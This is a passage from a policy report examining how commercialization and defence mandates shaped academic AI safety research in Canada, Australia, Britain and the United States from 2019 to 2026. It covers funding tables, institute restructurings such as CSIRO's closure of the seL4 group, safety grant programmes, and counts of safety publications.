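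Politicians wanted more commercial results too. At the House of Commons' Standing Committee on Science and Research (*Evidence*, 2025), AI minister Evan Solomon was asked how the government would balance private-sector collaboration with protecting Canadian intellectual property. He replied that encouraging the private sector was part of the institutes' mandate. He praised Martha White, a machine-learning professor in Edmonton who turned her research on water purification into a company. Kelly DeRidder, an opposition member, complained that Canada did excellent research but failed to make money from it, and pressed him for a plan to commercialize it.

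Safety got much less time. Near the end of the session, Maxime Blanchette-Joncas of the Bloc Québécois asked which kinds of AI models the government should strictly regulate or ban. Solomon said safety was "absolutely critical" and mentioned the $50 million safety institute and his work with Bengio. Blanchette-Joncas was not satisfied and asked for a written answer.

### The June 2026 strategy

The government launched its new strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026 and said it would make safety and security "paramount", according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). It promised the three institutes $130 million for commercialization programmes, including support for "founders-in-residence" who build start-ups from research. It promised the safety institute $50 million to track new risks, do technical research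 and evaluate AI models. The number of CIFAR chairs is to rise from 130 to nearly 200.

The $50 million is on top of the safety institute's original budget, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. The note also lists $24 million that the government provided in late 2024 to continue the national AI institutes' commercialization work.

| Announced | For commercialization at the three institutes | For the safety institute |
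|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $60 million over five years | Did not yet exist |
| 2024 | $24 million over two years | $50 million over five years |
| 2026 | $130 million | $50 million |
| Total | $214 million | $100 million |

By this count, the government has promised about twice as much for commercialization at the institutes as for the safety institute. The comparison is rough, because the sums cover different periods and chair holders can also spend their money on safety. It also leaves out the much larger sums Canada spends on commercializing AI elsewhere, such as through the industry clusters. Still, safety had no reserved money in 2021 and now has a substantial amount, so growth in commercial funding did not prevent safety funding from growing.

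The government's commercial demands on the institutes have grown since 2021, when it mainly wanted them to help businesses use AI. According to the 2026 strategy, the institutes "must convert more of their scientific breakthroughs into homegrown companies", though ISED sets no number for this. This is more demanding because founding a company can become a researcher's main job, while advising one can take only an afternoon away from her experiments.

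The $130 million is also more than the $108 million the institutes requested for commercialization and adoption, although the two figures may cover different programmes or years.

A venture fund also makes start-ups more attractive. The institutes had asked for $75 million of federal money to invest in companies founded by scientists. In January 2026, Mila and Inovia Capital, a Montreal investment firm, went ahead and launched the Venture Scientist Fund. It aims to raise US$100 million and back more than 55 companies. Start-ups from any of the three institutes can benefit, according to BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*.

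The fund could create a new conflict of interest. If a Mila researcher finds that a product from one of these start-ups is unsafe, she damages a company backed by a fund her own institute helped create. Mila could reduce the problem by asking outsiders to evaluate such products. Some of the start-ups may themselves work on safety. The strategy promises a certification scheme for trustworthy AI, which could create customers for companies that test AI systems.

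The government has commercial hopes even for the safety research it supports. The strategy says Canadian work on safe-by-design AI, such as LawZero's, could become a world-leading solution if developers scale it commercially. Commercial scaling might bring safe methods into wide use, but it would be less helpful for research showing that a profitable kind of system should not be built, because nobody can sell that finding.

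The extra chairs may do more for safety than the strategy's wording suggests. They would give about 70 more researchers long-term funding, which could go to safety research if the terms remain as flexible as before. An early group of six new chairs includes AJung Moon, an engineer at McGill University and Mila who develops ways to evaluate whether AI-powered robots are safe before they are used. Another, David Meger, works on robots for forests, oceans and industrial sites, according to McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*. Six appointments are too few to establish a trend, but they show that CIFAR still chooses safety researchers under a strategy meant to produce more start-ups.

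### New tasks for Mila and Amii

The government has since given Amii a $13 million programme to run, which will teach Canadians about AI. In September 2026 Solomon announced that Mila would lead the strategy's work on open-source AI, which people can typically download, change and use for free. Mila was still negotiating its federal funding for this work, and Solomon would say only that it was "in the tens of millions", according to McLauchlan.

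Mila will work with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Mila (2026) describes the aim as trustworthy open-source AI for everyone. The project could help safety researchers even if businesses are its main users, since academics could study the models without a company's permission. Whether Mila's researchers get time to study them will depend partly on the terms of the agreement, which Mila and the government had not settled when Solomon made the announcement.

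## National institutes in Australia and Britain drop lines of research, 2021 to 2026

National institutes in Australia and Britain closed existing projects, and their leaders had to explain why. Canada's national AI institutes, by contrast, were growing when they took on commercial work, so it is hard to identify a safety project they gave up for it.

### Australia closes the group behind seL4

In May 2021 CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, disbanded Trustworthy Systems, a group in its digital arm, Data61. The group had built seL4, the first operating system kernel with a mathematical proof that it works correctly. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls each program's access to the computer's memory and hardware, so a fault in it can expose everything else on the machine.

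Programmers usually look for faults by running software on many examples, but they can never try every case. The seL4 team wrote a precise description of what the kernel should do, then proved that its code always behaves as described. A computer checked the proof, which the team finished in 2009. Gernot Heiser, the group's founder, wrote in *There's more to it, Dr Marshall!* (2021), on his blog microkerneldude, that the team later proved that seL4 protects programs' data from tampering and unauthorised reading, and extended the proof of correctness to the binary code that the computer runs.

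If a hacker gets into a self-driving car through a faulty music app, for instance, seL4 can stop the app from reaching the memory of the program that steers, but it can't make that program recognise a pedestrian. The group had helped protect an autonomous military helicopter and autonomous army trucks from cyber attacks in a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The electric-car makers NIO and Li Auto were building self-driving systems on seL4.

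The group's work was still unfinished. A program can leak a secret through the time it takes to finish a task, even if no other program can read its memory. Neither seL4 nor any other operating system could fully prevent this. The team also had not proved seL4 correct on chips with several processors. Heiser listed these and other open problems on microkerneldude, in *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done*, whose title mocks CSIRO's reason for the closure.

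CSIRO had called the group's field mature and well supported elsewhere, according to InnovationAus, an Australian technology news site. The closure was part of a restructuring that put up to 70 jobs at Data61 at risk. CSIRO also planned to create about 100 other jobs under a new strategy built around AI. A week earlier, the federal budget had included A$124 million for AI.

### The chief executive's reasons

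On 3 June 2021 CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, defended the decision to drop the seL4 team at a Senate hearing. Sadler reports in *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped* that Marshall called the technology "very mature" and open source, which made it difficult to build an industry on it or produce a national benefit. CSIRO had concluded that a company based on the work was "not really feasible in Australia". AI was the agency's priority, and Marshall expected it to bring greater national benefit.

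Marshall's point about open source is reasonable if the aim is to earn money, because anyone can use seL4 for free and its inventors would struggle to build a business on licence fees. But a free kernel that prevents attacks on cars and power stations may benefit the public greatly even if it earns its inventors nothing. Much safety research is similarly hard to profit from, because a method for preventing harm is most useful when everyone can copy it.

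Heiser disputed almost all of this. He said calling seL4 finished was like calling solid-state electronics finished once the first transistor radio had shipped. He said the technology had already led to several start-ups, the latest only weeks before, as well as defence projects and work to protect Australia's critical infrastructure. He added that if CSIRO kept only research that could become a start-up, it would have to shut down most of Data61.

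The group also had outside income. Marshall told the senators that its contracts had made it easier for the University of New South Wales (UNSW) to take the team on. According to Heiser, CSIRO returned money from the US Air Force for research on timing leaks. The form of a commercialization mandate can matter as much as its strength. With that income, Trustworthy Systems might have done quite well under a matching requirement, which rewards a lab for bringing in partners, but it failed a test based on founding an Australian company.

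The iTnews article *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline* reports that the Chinese company Li Auto and Singapore's research agency, A*STAR, showed interest in acquiring the seL4 team. Both evidently saw some value in the work, but their profits would not have met a test of benefit to Australia.

Less than two weeks after CSIRO confirmed the closure, UNSW stepped in with six months of funding for the team. Heiser was fairly confident that this would allow him to find enough money to last well into the following year. But more than half the team had left in the 12 months before the rescue, taking some of their skills with them. As with Mila and LawZero, counting only the research at CSIRO would overstate the national loss. Much of the loss would also be missed if the count began on the day of the closure.

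### How much of this was commercial pressure?

seL4 is one of the clearest cases of its kind because Marshall openly applied a commercial test to assurance research, meaning research that gives people grounds to trust a system. But it is an imperfect example of a commercialization mandate displacing AI safety research, because Marshall presented the test as CSIRO's own judgement rather than a government condition. The group also worked mainly on software verification, which counts as AI safety research only under a broad definition, and only when it protects systems that contain AI.

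The move to AI was also a separate cause, and perhaps the larger one. The restructuring affected several other groups, which is hard to explain by the business prospects of one kernel. Heiser told InnovationAus that if CSIRO wanted to do nothing but AI, his team was "surplus to requirements". Because both reasons favored dropping the group, nobody can tell whether CSIRO would have kept it if a company had looked feasible.

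Heiser thought the AI strategy was a reason to keep the research on trustworthy systems. He quoted Daniel Potts of Ghost Locomotion, a self-driving car company, who argued that AI research would have much less impact on real products without it. A senator had asked Marshall how much CSIRO was spending to make AI in things like autonomous cars robust and safe from hackers.

CSIRO answered in writing in July 2021 that it could not give an accurate figure because security was part of larger projects, but it listed eight relevant areas of work. Two clearly involved AI safety. One was finding vulnerabilities in AI systems and other software, along with countermeasures, and the other was making AI systems more trustworthy. Most of the rest used AI to solve other problems, such as detecting phishing emails and fake news.

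At the time of the closure, CSIRO had also said it planned to "strengthen" its work on cyber security and trustworthy AI, according to iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*. Data61 may therefore have shifted effort from verified software to the safety of AI models, which is closer to what most people now mean by AI safety. Without staff numbers or budgets, it is impossible to know whether this work grew as much as Trustworthy Systems shrank.

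### The Alan Turing Institute narrows its programme

In Britain the pressure came mostly from other sources. The government set up the Alan Turing Institute in 2015 as a national institute for data science and added AI to its remit in 2017. The institute is a charity whose members are five universities and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), its main public funder.

In March 2023 the Alan Turing Institute (2023) published a new strategy, Turing 2.0, to concentrate on three "grand challenges": defence and national security, health, and the environment. An independent review later found "strong evidence" of high-quality research, according to the institute's response in EPSRC (2024). But *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (Times Higher Education, 2024) reported that the review also found serious problems with how the institute was run.

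EPSRC then awarded the Alan Turing Institute £100 million of core funding over five years, starting at £18 million in 2024–25 and rising to £22 million in 2028–29. According to its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), the institute's new direction was in line with EPSRC's conditions. Managers reviewed more than 100 research projects and decided to close, complete or spin out 78 that did not fit that direction. Jean Innes, the chief executive, wrote that the choices were no reflection on the quality of the work.

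Although this was core funding, the board and its funder largely decided what research it would support, and a researcher whose topic fell outside the three challenges had little protection. Canada's flexible research chairs give their holders more of that choice.

News accounts name only some of the subjects that were cut. *Alan Turing Institute faces toxic culture accusations* (Faragher, 2025) reports that research on online safety, housing and health inequality was closing in August 2025, when about 50 staff had recently learned that they were at risk of redundancy. BusinessCloud also lists AI ethics. Work on AI ethics may well count as safety research, and so may some work on online safety, depending on whether AI causes the harm. Research on housing and health inequality mostly does not.

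The number of safety projects that the institute cut against researchers' wishes is therefore unknown, but 78 is certainly far too high. Some of the 78 had finished, and others moved elsewhere. BusinessCloud reports that the institute shut down or transferred a quarter of its projects, which would be about 26 of the 104 then in its portfolio.

In the institute's accounts, the reserve for its safe and ethical AI programme fell from £0.8 million to £0.6 million in the year to March 2025. This is not necessarily a cut, because a reserve also falls when a programme spends its money as planned.

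### The minister asks for defence

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the science and technology secretary, wrote to Douglas Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute, that he wanted defence, national security and "sovereign" capabilities (those Britain can rely on without other countries) at the core of its work. He suggested new leadership and made further government investment depend on "delivery of the vision" in his letter, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. The institute's other activity would have to be "reoriented" to support this focus, Computer Weekly reported in *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*.

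The institute reviewed its projects in the financial year that ended in March 2025, and in April its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said it would take forward only 22 of 104. Both came before Kyle's letter, although some accounts link the 78 projects to it. Most of the narrowing therefore came from the earlier strategy and the funder's conditions, and the letter put pressure on the work that remained.

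Defence had also become an important source of income before Kyle wrote. In 2024–25 the institute's trading subsidiary, which receives the income from its defence and security partnership, brought in £14.4 million, or 29% of the group's total. The subsidiary made a small surplus that year, while the charity itself spent £9.5 million more than it received. Income from government contracts rose from £2.86 million in 2020–21 to £12.94 million in 2024–25, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*. The institute was drawing down its reserves, so it had good financial reasons to do more defence work even without a minister's letter.

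Innes and Gurr replied in August that the institute would "step up" its defence work, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). Work on health and the environment would continue where it supported the government's missions and the interests of philanthropic and private funders. Research on how AI affects society received no such assurance. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reported that leaders allegedly told a staff meeting in September that digital society and policy did not interest ministers. The institute's annual report still describes a "developing" digital society and policy function, but one that works "in response to demand".

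That arrangement could suit urgent questions from government departments, but it would be less suited to research on harms that no department had asked about or that a department had caused. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the country needed a body to give "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI, and he had wanted the Turing to be that body.

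In November 2025, a parliamentarian asked how ministers would stop a new cyber-defence programme from affecting funding for other AI research. Lloyd (2025), in *Alan Turing Institute*, answered for the government that health and the environment remained among the institute's grand challenges, but named no safeguard for their budgets.

Innes had announced her resignation on 4 September, after months of unrest. She said it was the right time for new leadership because the transformation was nearly complete, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025). Late in 2024, 93 staff had signed a letter saying they had no confidence in the leadership, and in August 2025 whistleblowers complained to the Charity Commission. The unrest makes it harder to attribute lost research to any one cause, since people also leave an institute they think is badly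 run.

Defence work can include safety research. The Turing helped found the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of government, companies and academics that studies security threats related to AI. Its new project on power grids, water and other critical infrastructure will develop tests for AI systems that help defend them. A shift from AI ethics to this kind of work would redirect safety research, and might even increase the total. But researchers would be asking whether an enemy can attack an AI system, rather than whether the system treats people fairly.

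### The case for focus

The government had a serious argument for intervening. A spokesperson told Times Higher Education that the institute relied heavily on public money, so ministers could fairly have some say in its future. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, told Parliament that he wanted the institute to move from a broad portfolio to a more focused model (Vallance, 2025, *Alan Turing Institute*). Innes herself said the crucial lesson of the institute's first ten years was the need to focus.

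Outside critics went further. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, said the institute had fallen behind the frontier of AI research, spread itself too thin and ignored defence, according to UKTN (2025). An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) defended the closures and cited criticism that the institute had failed to prepare the government for major advances in AI. If these critics are right, the old portfolio was not necessarily good for safety either, because a hundred small projects may produce many papers but no team able to test the most advanced models.

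But the argument for focus doesn't explain the choice of subject. The government could have asked the Turing to concentrate on evaluating AI systems, which would also have meant closing dozens of projects. Britain had by then funded AI safety through another government body, so ministers may have seen less need for the Turing to work on it.

In April 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder that includes EPSRC, published a midterm review of the Alan Turing Institute. According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the panel found clear evidence of scientific excellence but concluded that value for money and alignment with national strategy were "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, which would in effect replace the three grand challenges of 2023.

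The panel also wanted the institute to bring back external scientific advice and scrutiny. Outside scientists could argue for a safety question that has no powerful sponsor, although they would still have to fit it into the institute's security mission.

UKRI asked the Alan Turing Institute for a plan and measures of success by September 2026, to be followed by an independent assessment. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that an academic review had found "positive progress" and concluded that the institute was on the right trajectory. This bodes well for the institute's survival, but value for money doesn't measure how much safety research it does. Stan's *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (2026) reported that the institute's new chief executive, George Williamson, had argued in October that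 Britain needs its own AI because other countries could cut off access to theirs.

### UKRI moves money towards government priorities

The Turing's experience was part of a wider change in British research funding. In December 2025 UKRI divided its budget into four "buckets" covering curiosity-driven research, government and societal priorities, support for innovative companies, and research infrastructure and training, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025).

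| UKRI spending | 2026–27 | 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | £3,653 million | Broadly flat |
| Government and societal priorities | £1,924 million | £2,176 million |
| AI research, within those priorities | £143 million | £397 million |

The AI budget grows by £254 million while the whole priorities bucket grows by £252 million, so the other priorities together get slightly less than before. Vallance has argued that separate buckets protect basic research from the demand for quick results. Curiosity-driven research keeps the largest of these budgets, but it is flat and so buys less each year as prices rise.

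UKRI's AI budget will nearly triple between 2026–27 and 2029–30, and AI safety researchers could gain by competing for it. But if spending on safety stayed at its 2026–27 level, its share of the budget would fall by almost two-thirds. Whether safety's share shrinks depends on how UKRI divides the money.

### Defence and commerce compared

| | Data61 | Alan Turing Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Work that lost support | The seL4 group | Projects outside the new strategy, including some on online safety and AI ethics |
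| Main reasons | AI was the priority; no Australian company seemed feasible | Too many projects; later, the demand for defence work |
| Work that gained | AI, including trustworthy AI | Defence and national security, including AI security |
| Evidence of commercial pressure | Strong | Weak |

Commerce played only a small part at the Turing, mainly through private funders whose interests could help health and environmental projects continue. Kyle wanted research that industry could not or would not do, which is almost the opposite of Marshall's test. Researchers in both countries still lost support because their work did not match what those who controlled the money wanted. Apparently, any strong outside mandate can displace research, including a commercialization mandate.

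A study might find that labs with a commercialization mandate do as little safety research as labs without one. If the labs without a mandate included institutes under pressure to serve defence, this result would not show that commercial pressure is harmless.

Two cases also can't show how often mandates have this effect. Both became news because researchers lost their jobs or their projects and protested. An institute that accepted a mandate and kept its safety team would have attracted far less attention.

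Commercial and defence mandates probably discourage different kinds of safety research. A company has little reason to pay for evidence that its product harms people, but a defence ministry may be willing to fund a search for flaws in commercial AI that an enemy could exploit. The ministry has less reason to fund a study of whether its own armed forces rely too heavily on AI.

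## Public money reserved for safety research in the United States and Britain, 2023 to 2026

A government that wants commercial results from academic labs can still set money aside for safety research. The money protects that research only if it lasts and pays for work academics would not have done anyway.

It can be hard to tell whether a grant has increased a lab's safety research. Suppose a lab spends $2 million a year of its core funding on safety, then wins a safety grant worth $1 million a year. If it keeps spending the $2 million, its total safety spending rises to $3 million. But if it moves $1 million of core funding to company partnerships, the total stays at $2 million, even though it spends the whole grant on safety.

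### The National Science Foundation's AI institutes

The National Science Foundation (NSF) supports 29 AI institutes in the United States, each of which brings together several universities and other organisations to work on one subject. Its most recent call for new institutes, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023), offered each one $16 million to $20 million over four to five years.

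NSF wanted "use-inspired" research, in which scientists advance AI by working on a practical problem such as discovering new materials. It also expected the institutes to work with companies and speed up the use of AI in industry. But it warned that proposals without ambitious basic research were unlikely to succeed. NSF banned applicants from offering to share the cost, so a university couldn't improve its chances by promising a company's money. The French call of 2018, by contrast, was open only to applicants that already had such promises.

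Capital One and Intel agreed to donate money to NSF for some of the institutes. They took no part in the scientific review, but NSF could afterwards show them the proposals it was considering and ask for their views. In return for the money, they were entitled to a free licence to use inventions from the research they helped fund. Universities could hold back data and software long enough to file a patent application, but NSF required them to publish all their results promptly.

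These terms give companies much less power than they had at many American research centres in 1990, where they could have information deleted from papers. The companies also pay NSF rather than the institutes, so an institute that publishes an unwelcome result has less reason to fear for its budget.

The call made safety a condition of some of the money. Institutes on the theme "Strengthening AI" had to work on alignment, which NSF described as how well a system's behaviour matches the facts, human intentions and society's expectations. They also had to include rigorous plans to evaluate it. Under such a rule, a lab that wins the main grant has to do safety work itself.

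At least three institutes have worked on making AI safer or more trustworthy. The University of Maryland leads TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society. In August 2026, TRAILS awarded more than $515,000 to five teams working on subjects including safer autonomous drones and how to restore trust after an AI system fails (TRAILS, 2026). In 2025, NSF chose ARIA, led by Brown University, to develop AI assistants that are safer and adapt better to their users.

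The third, AI2ES, was led by the University of Oklahoma and studied trustworthy AI for weather, climate and coastal oceanography. In 2025 NSF declined to renew its five-year grant. The institute's director, Amy McGovern, said the decision "destroys AI2ES", according to FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding*. NSF gave no clear reason and said more awards were possible if Congress provided the money. The Trump administration had by then cut back NSF's grants and proposed deep cuts to weather and ocean research, so AI2ES may have lost its grant more because of its link to climate than because of its work on trustworthy AI.

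NSF still renews some institutes. In June 2026 it renewed one on AI and physics led by MIT, according to Granted, a website about grants, but it had no open call for new institutes.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF also started a programme solely for safety research, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). It offered $10 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024, in partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total. The donors could observe the review of proposals, but NSF chose which to fund.

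The rules made it difficult to pass off ordinary AI research as safety research. NSF excluded projects in which safety was mainly a by-product of better performance on standard tasks. Each team had to explain in plain English what "safe" meant for its system, state the conditions under which the system would stay safe, and describe how it would test this. Teams requesting more than $800,000, up to the $1.5 million limit, also had to run experiments on a real system.

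NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects in the first round. Researchers at the University of Virginia, for example, planned to create rare but realistic situations that make self-driving software fail, then improve the software so it would not fail the same way again. A Harvard team planned to develop mathematical assurances that generative AI would behave as intended. Only two projects were clearly about generative AI. Most of the others dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems or general methods for controlling machines that learn.

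The programme was small beside the rest of NSF's AI spending, which NSF's *Super Intelligence* puts at more than $700 million a year. (The title is the government's name for AI since September 2026.)

| NSF funding | Average per year |
|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, fiscal years 2023 and 2024 | $10 million |
| One AI institute under the 2023 call | About $4 million |
| All AI research and related investment, as listed in late 2026 | More than $700 million |

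The safety programme's yearly budget was about 1.4% of the current total, or enough to run two and a half institutes. Safety's share of NSF's spending is higher than that, because institutes such as TRAILS and ordinary computer science grants can also pay for safety research.

NSF planned only two rounds from the start, and the second deadline for proposals was in January 2024, a year before Trump returned to office. His administration therefore did not cut the programme short, though it could have renewed it. NSF has since archived the programme and lists no later call. The smaller grants lasted at most three years, and the first of them date from 2023, according to *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023). Their holders will therefore need new money around the end of 2026.

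### NIST changes its agreements with researchers

Politics had a more obvious effect at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In 2023 NIST announced a consortium of more than 280 organisations to help develop guidelines and measurements for AI. The consortium was linked to NIST's US AI Safety Institute, and consortium members signed a research agreement with NIST.

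In March 2025 members received a new version of this agreement. The earlier version had encouraged them to help find and fix AI models that discriminate by gender, race, age or wealth. According to a news report, *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*, the new version dropped this, along with work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin. The new agreement instead stressed reducing "ideological bias" and improving economic competitiveness.

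Under the agreements, members contribute their own expertise, products, data or models rather than receiving grants, so the new wording did not take money away from any university lab. But academics could see from it which kinds of safety research the government no longer wanted, and those who hoped for federal grants had reason to pay attention.

Later in 2025, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it also dropped "safety" from the consortium's name. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. NIST said much of the earlier work would continue, but it added innovation, investment and "economically beneficial adoption" to the consortium's aims.

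The consortium still covers some safety research. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium* (2026) lists chemical and biological security, methods for evaluating AI, and even the effects of bias among the consortium's areas of work. NIST has therefore given up less than the new names suggest. The clearest losses are in the subjects that the 2025 agreement removed, which suggests redirection within safety research more than a general retreat from it.

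### AI Forge

The same administration has also promised new money for safety. In June 2026 NSF and DARPA, the defence research agency, announced AI Forge, a programme of university research. It covers interpretability, adversarial robustness (whether a system keeps working properly when someone attacks it) and AI control, which includes tools for keeping a model's behaviour within set limits and open to checking. NSF said many important AI problems in national security remained underexplored because they "lack immediate commercial applications".

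Critics of commercialization mandates make a similar argument, but this one comes from a government that is keen on commercial AI. DARPA (2026) says AI Forge should complement companies' research, not duplicate it. But it also wants to make these subjects less risky for AI companies to invest in, so that they eventually pay for some of the work themselves.

The companies already have some influence over the programme. Eight of them joined officials from defence, intelligence and other agencies at a workshop to define the research problems, according to DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026). They will also sit in the forum that chooses and manages projects. DARPA asked interested universities for evidence that they had turned research into products, for example by licensing inventions. A lab with a strong commercial record may therefore get this safety money more easily than one that has done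 only theory.

DARPA also wants participants to share the intellectual property from each project, preferably under a licence that lets anyone use it. This would keep a single company from owning the results, but it does not guarantee that researchers can publish everything they find about a military system.

Projects will receive from $750,000 to $3 million or more but last no longer than a year. The funding is generous for a team that already has staff and equipment, but the projects are as short as many of those funded by Canada's safety grants. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants could last three or four times as long. According to a 2026 NSF announcement, the agency also supports the AI Efficiency Challenge, an applied competition that offers up to $3.5 million per project for making AI more efficient and expects teams to work closely with the organisations that will use the results.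 The largest safety projects may therefore receive about as much money as the applied ones, though they may run for different lengths of time.

AI Forge also emphasises different safety questions from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which excluded research on defending AI against attackers. That research is now one of AI Forge's three subjects. A researcher who worked on rare failures in power grids may have to present her work as research on a military problem. A researcher who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident probably could not lead a project.

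The programme had paid for little research by the autumn. DARPA's *AI Forge* says that nearly 130 universities responded to the request for information, but GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed no active projects in August.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's reserved funding comes mainly through the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The government renamed the body, formerly the AI Safety Institute, in February 2025, but the institute's support for academics grew afterwards.

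Its largest fund is the Alignment Project, for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The government announced it in July 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The UK AI Security Institute reported that the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropic funders and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, so part of the money comes from private sources outside Britain.

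Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101 and announced the first 60 winners, about one for every 13 applications. The winning projects were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which also promised a second round. Grants can reach £1 million, and sometimes more, according to the government's *The Alignment Project*. An equal split of the £27 million would give each winner about £450,000.

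OpenAI provides about a fifth of the money in a fund led by a government institute. An academic who wants to study a weakness in OpenAI's models can apply to the fund instead of asking the company for a contract, which should make it easier to publish unfavorable results. OpenAI could still decline to pay into a later round if it disliked the results.

Like Canada's safety institute, the Alignment Project has commercial aims. At its launch, it offered venture capital for "commercial alignment solutions" alongside grants and free computing.

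The UK AI Security Institute also offers smaller grants through its Challenge Fund, which gives academics and non-profits £50,000 to £200,000 per project and asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". In a separate programme, the institute has awarded 20 grants for research on what happens when AI spreads through systems such as healthcare and energy (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). Some of this research resembles the work on AI and society that the Alan Turing Institute was cutting back, so Britain may have kept more of that work than the Turing's losses suggest.

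The sums are modest next to UKRI's £143 million for AI research in 2026–27. If the Alignment Project's winners spent all £27 million that year, their spending would equal 19% of that amount. If they spread it evenly over three years, each year's spending would equal about 6% of that amount, and some of it would go to universities abroad. UKRI's AI budget is due to nearly triple by 2029–30, so the Alignment Project would have to grow about as fast to keep pace.

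### Did the grants add safety research?

The large number of applications to the Alignment Project suggests that many academics wanted to do safety research and lacked the money. It is weaker evidence that the grants created new work, because researchers can describe projects they had already planned in terms that suit a funder. The Challenge Fund's condition has the same weakness because it relies on applicants to say what they would have done without a grant.

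The Alignment Project could provide a better test. If all 60 winners came from the shortlist, 41 shortlisted teams went unfunded, and their proposals were probably not much worse than those that won. If these teams do nearly as much safety research as the winners, the grants mostly paid for work that would have happened anyway. Neither the British nor the American funders appear to have published such a comparison.

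The funders haven't reported how many of their grants went to labs with a commercialization mandate. A safety grant would not count towards the company income that such a lab is required to raise, so the director might still move staff not funded by the grant off safety research to meet that requirement.

A project grant also cannot protect a team if its institute decides to close it. CSIRO, for example, closed the seL4 group even though the group had outside income.

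## How much safety research academic AI produces, 2019 to 2026

Academics publish far more safety research than they did in 2019, though they might have published even more without commercialization mandates. The total is uncertain because estimates of safety's share of AI papers range from about 2% to 16%.

Most of the evidence comes from three counts of safety papers. They cover different sets of papers and define safety differently, and none compares labs that have a commercialization mandate with labs that don't.

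### Safety's share of all AI articles

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which works with CSET to track scientific publishing, has the broadest count. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, covered 2017 to 2022 and also put the share at 2%.

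ETO defines safety research as work focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. The definition includes research on robustness, explainability, alignment and unwanted bias, but excludes most privacy research and much public policy work. For example, a method to stop credit-scoring software from discriminating would count, but a philosopher's argument about what fairness means would not.

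ETO's newer data cover 2019 to 2024. American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, which ETO says is 21% of the world total, so the total must be about 56,000. The same calculation gives between 1.8 and 1.9 million articles for AI as a whole, so safety's share is about 3%.

| Country | Safety articles | All AI articles | Safety's share | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles |
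|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 44,181 | 3.4% | 137% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| France | 1,159 | 40,424 | 2.9% | 109% | 11% |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |

In all six countries, safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole.

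ETO finds these articles with software trained on examples that its staff labelled. According to ETO's *Documentation*, 73.1% of the test articles that the software marked as safety research were correctly marked, and it found 79.8% of the safety research articles in the test set. At these rates, if the software marks 1,000 articles, about 731 are correct and it has missed about 185 others. The two kinds of error partly cancel out, leaving a true total of about 916.

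The software may do worse on AI research as a whole, because ETO chose some of its test articles from places where safety research was likely to appear. When very few articles are about safety, even a low rate of false alarms means that many of the articles labelled as safety research are not. Researchers at CSET also found the task hard. When they labelled 256 of the articles a second time, they agreed with the first label only 75% of the time.

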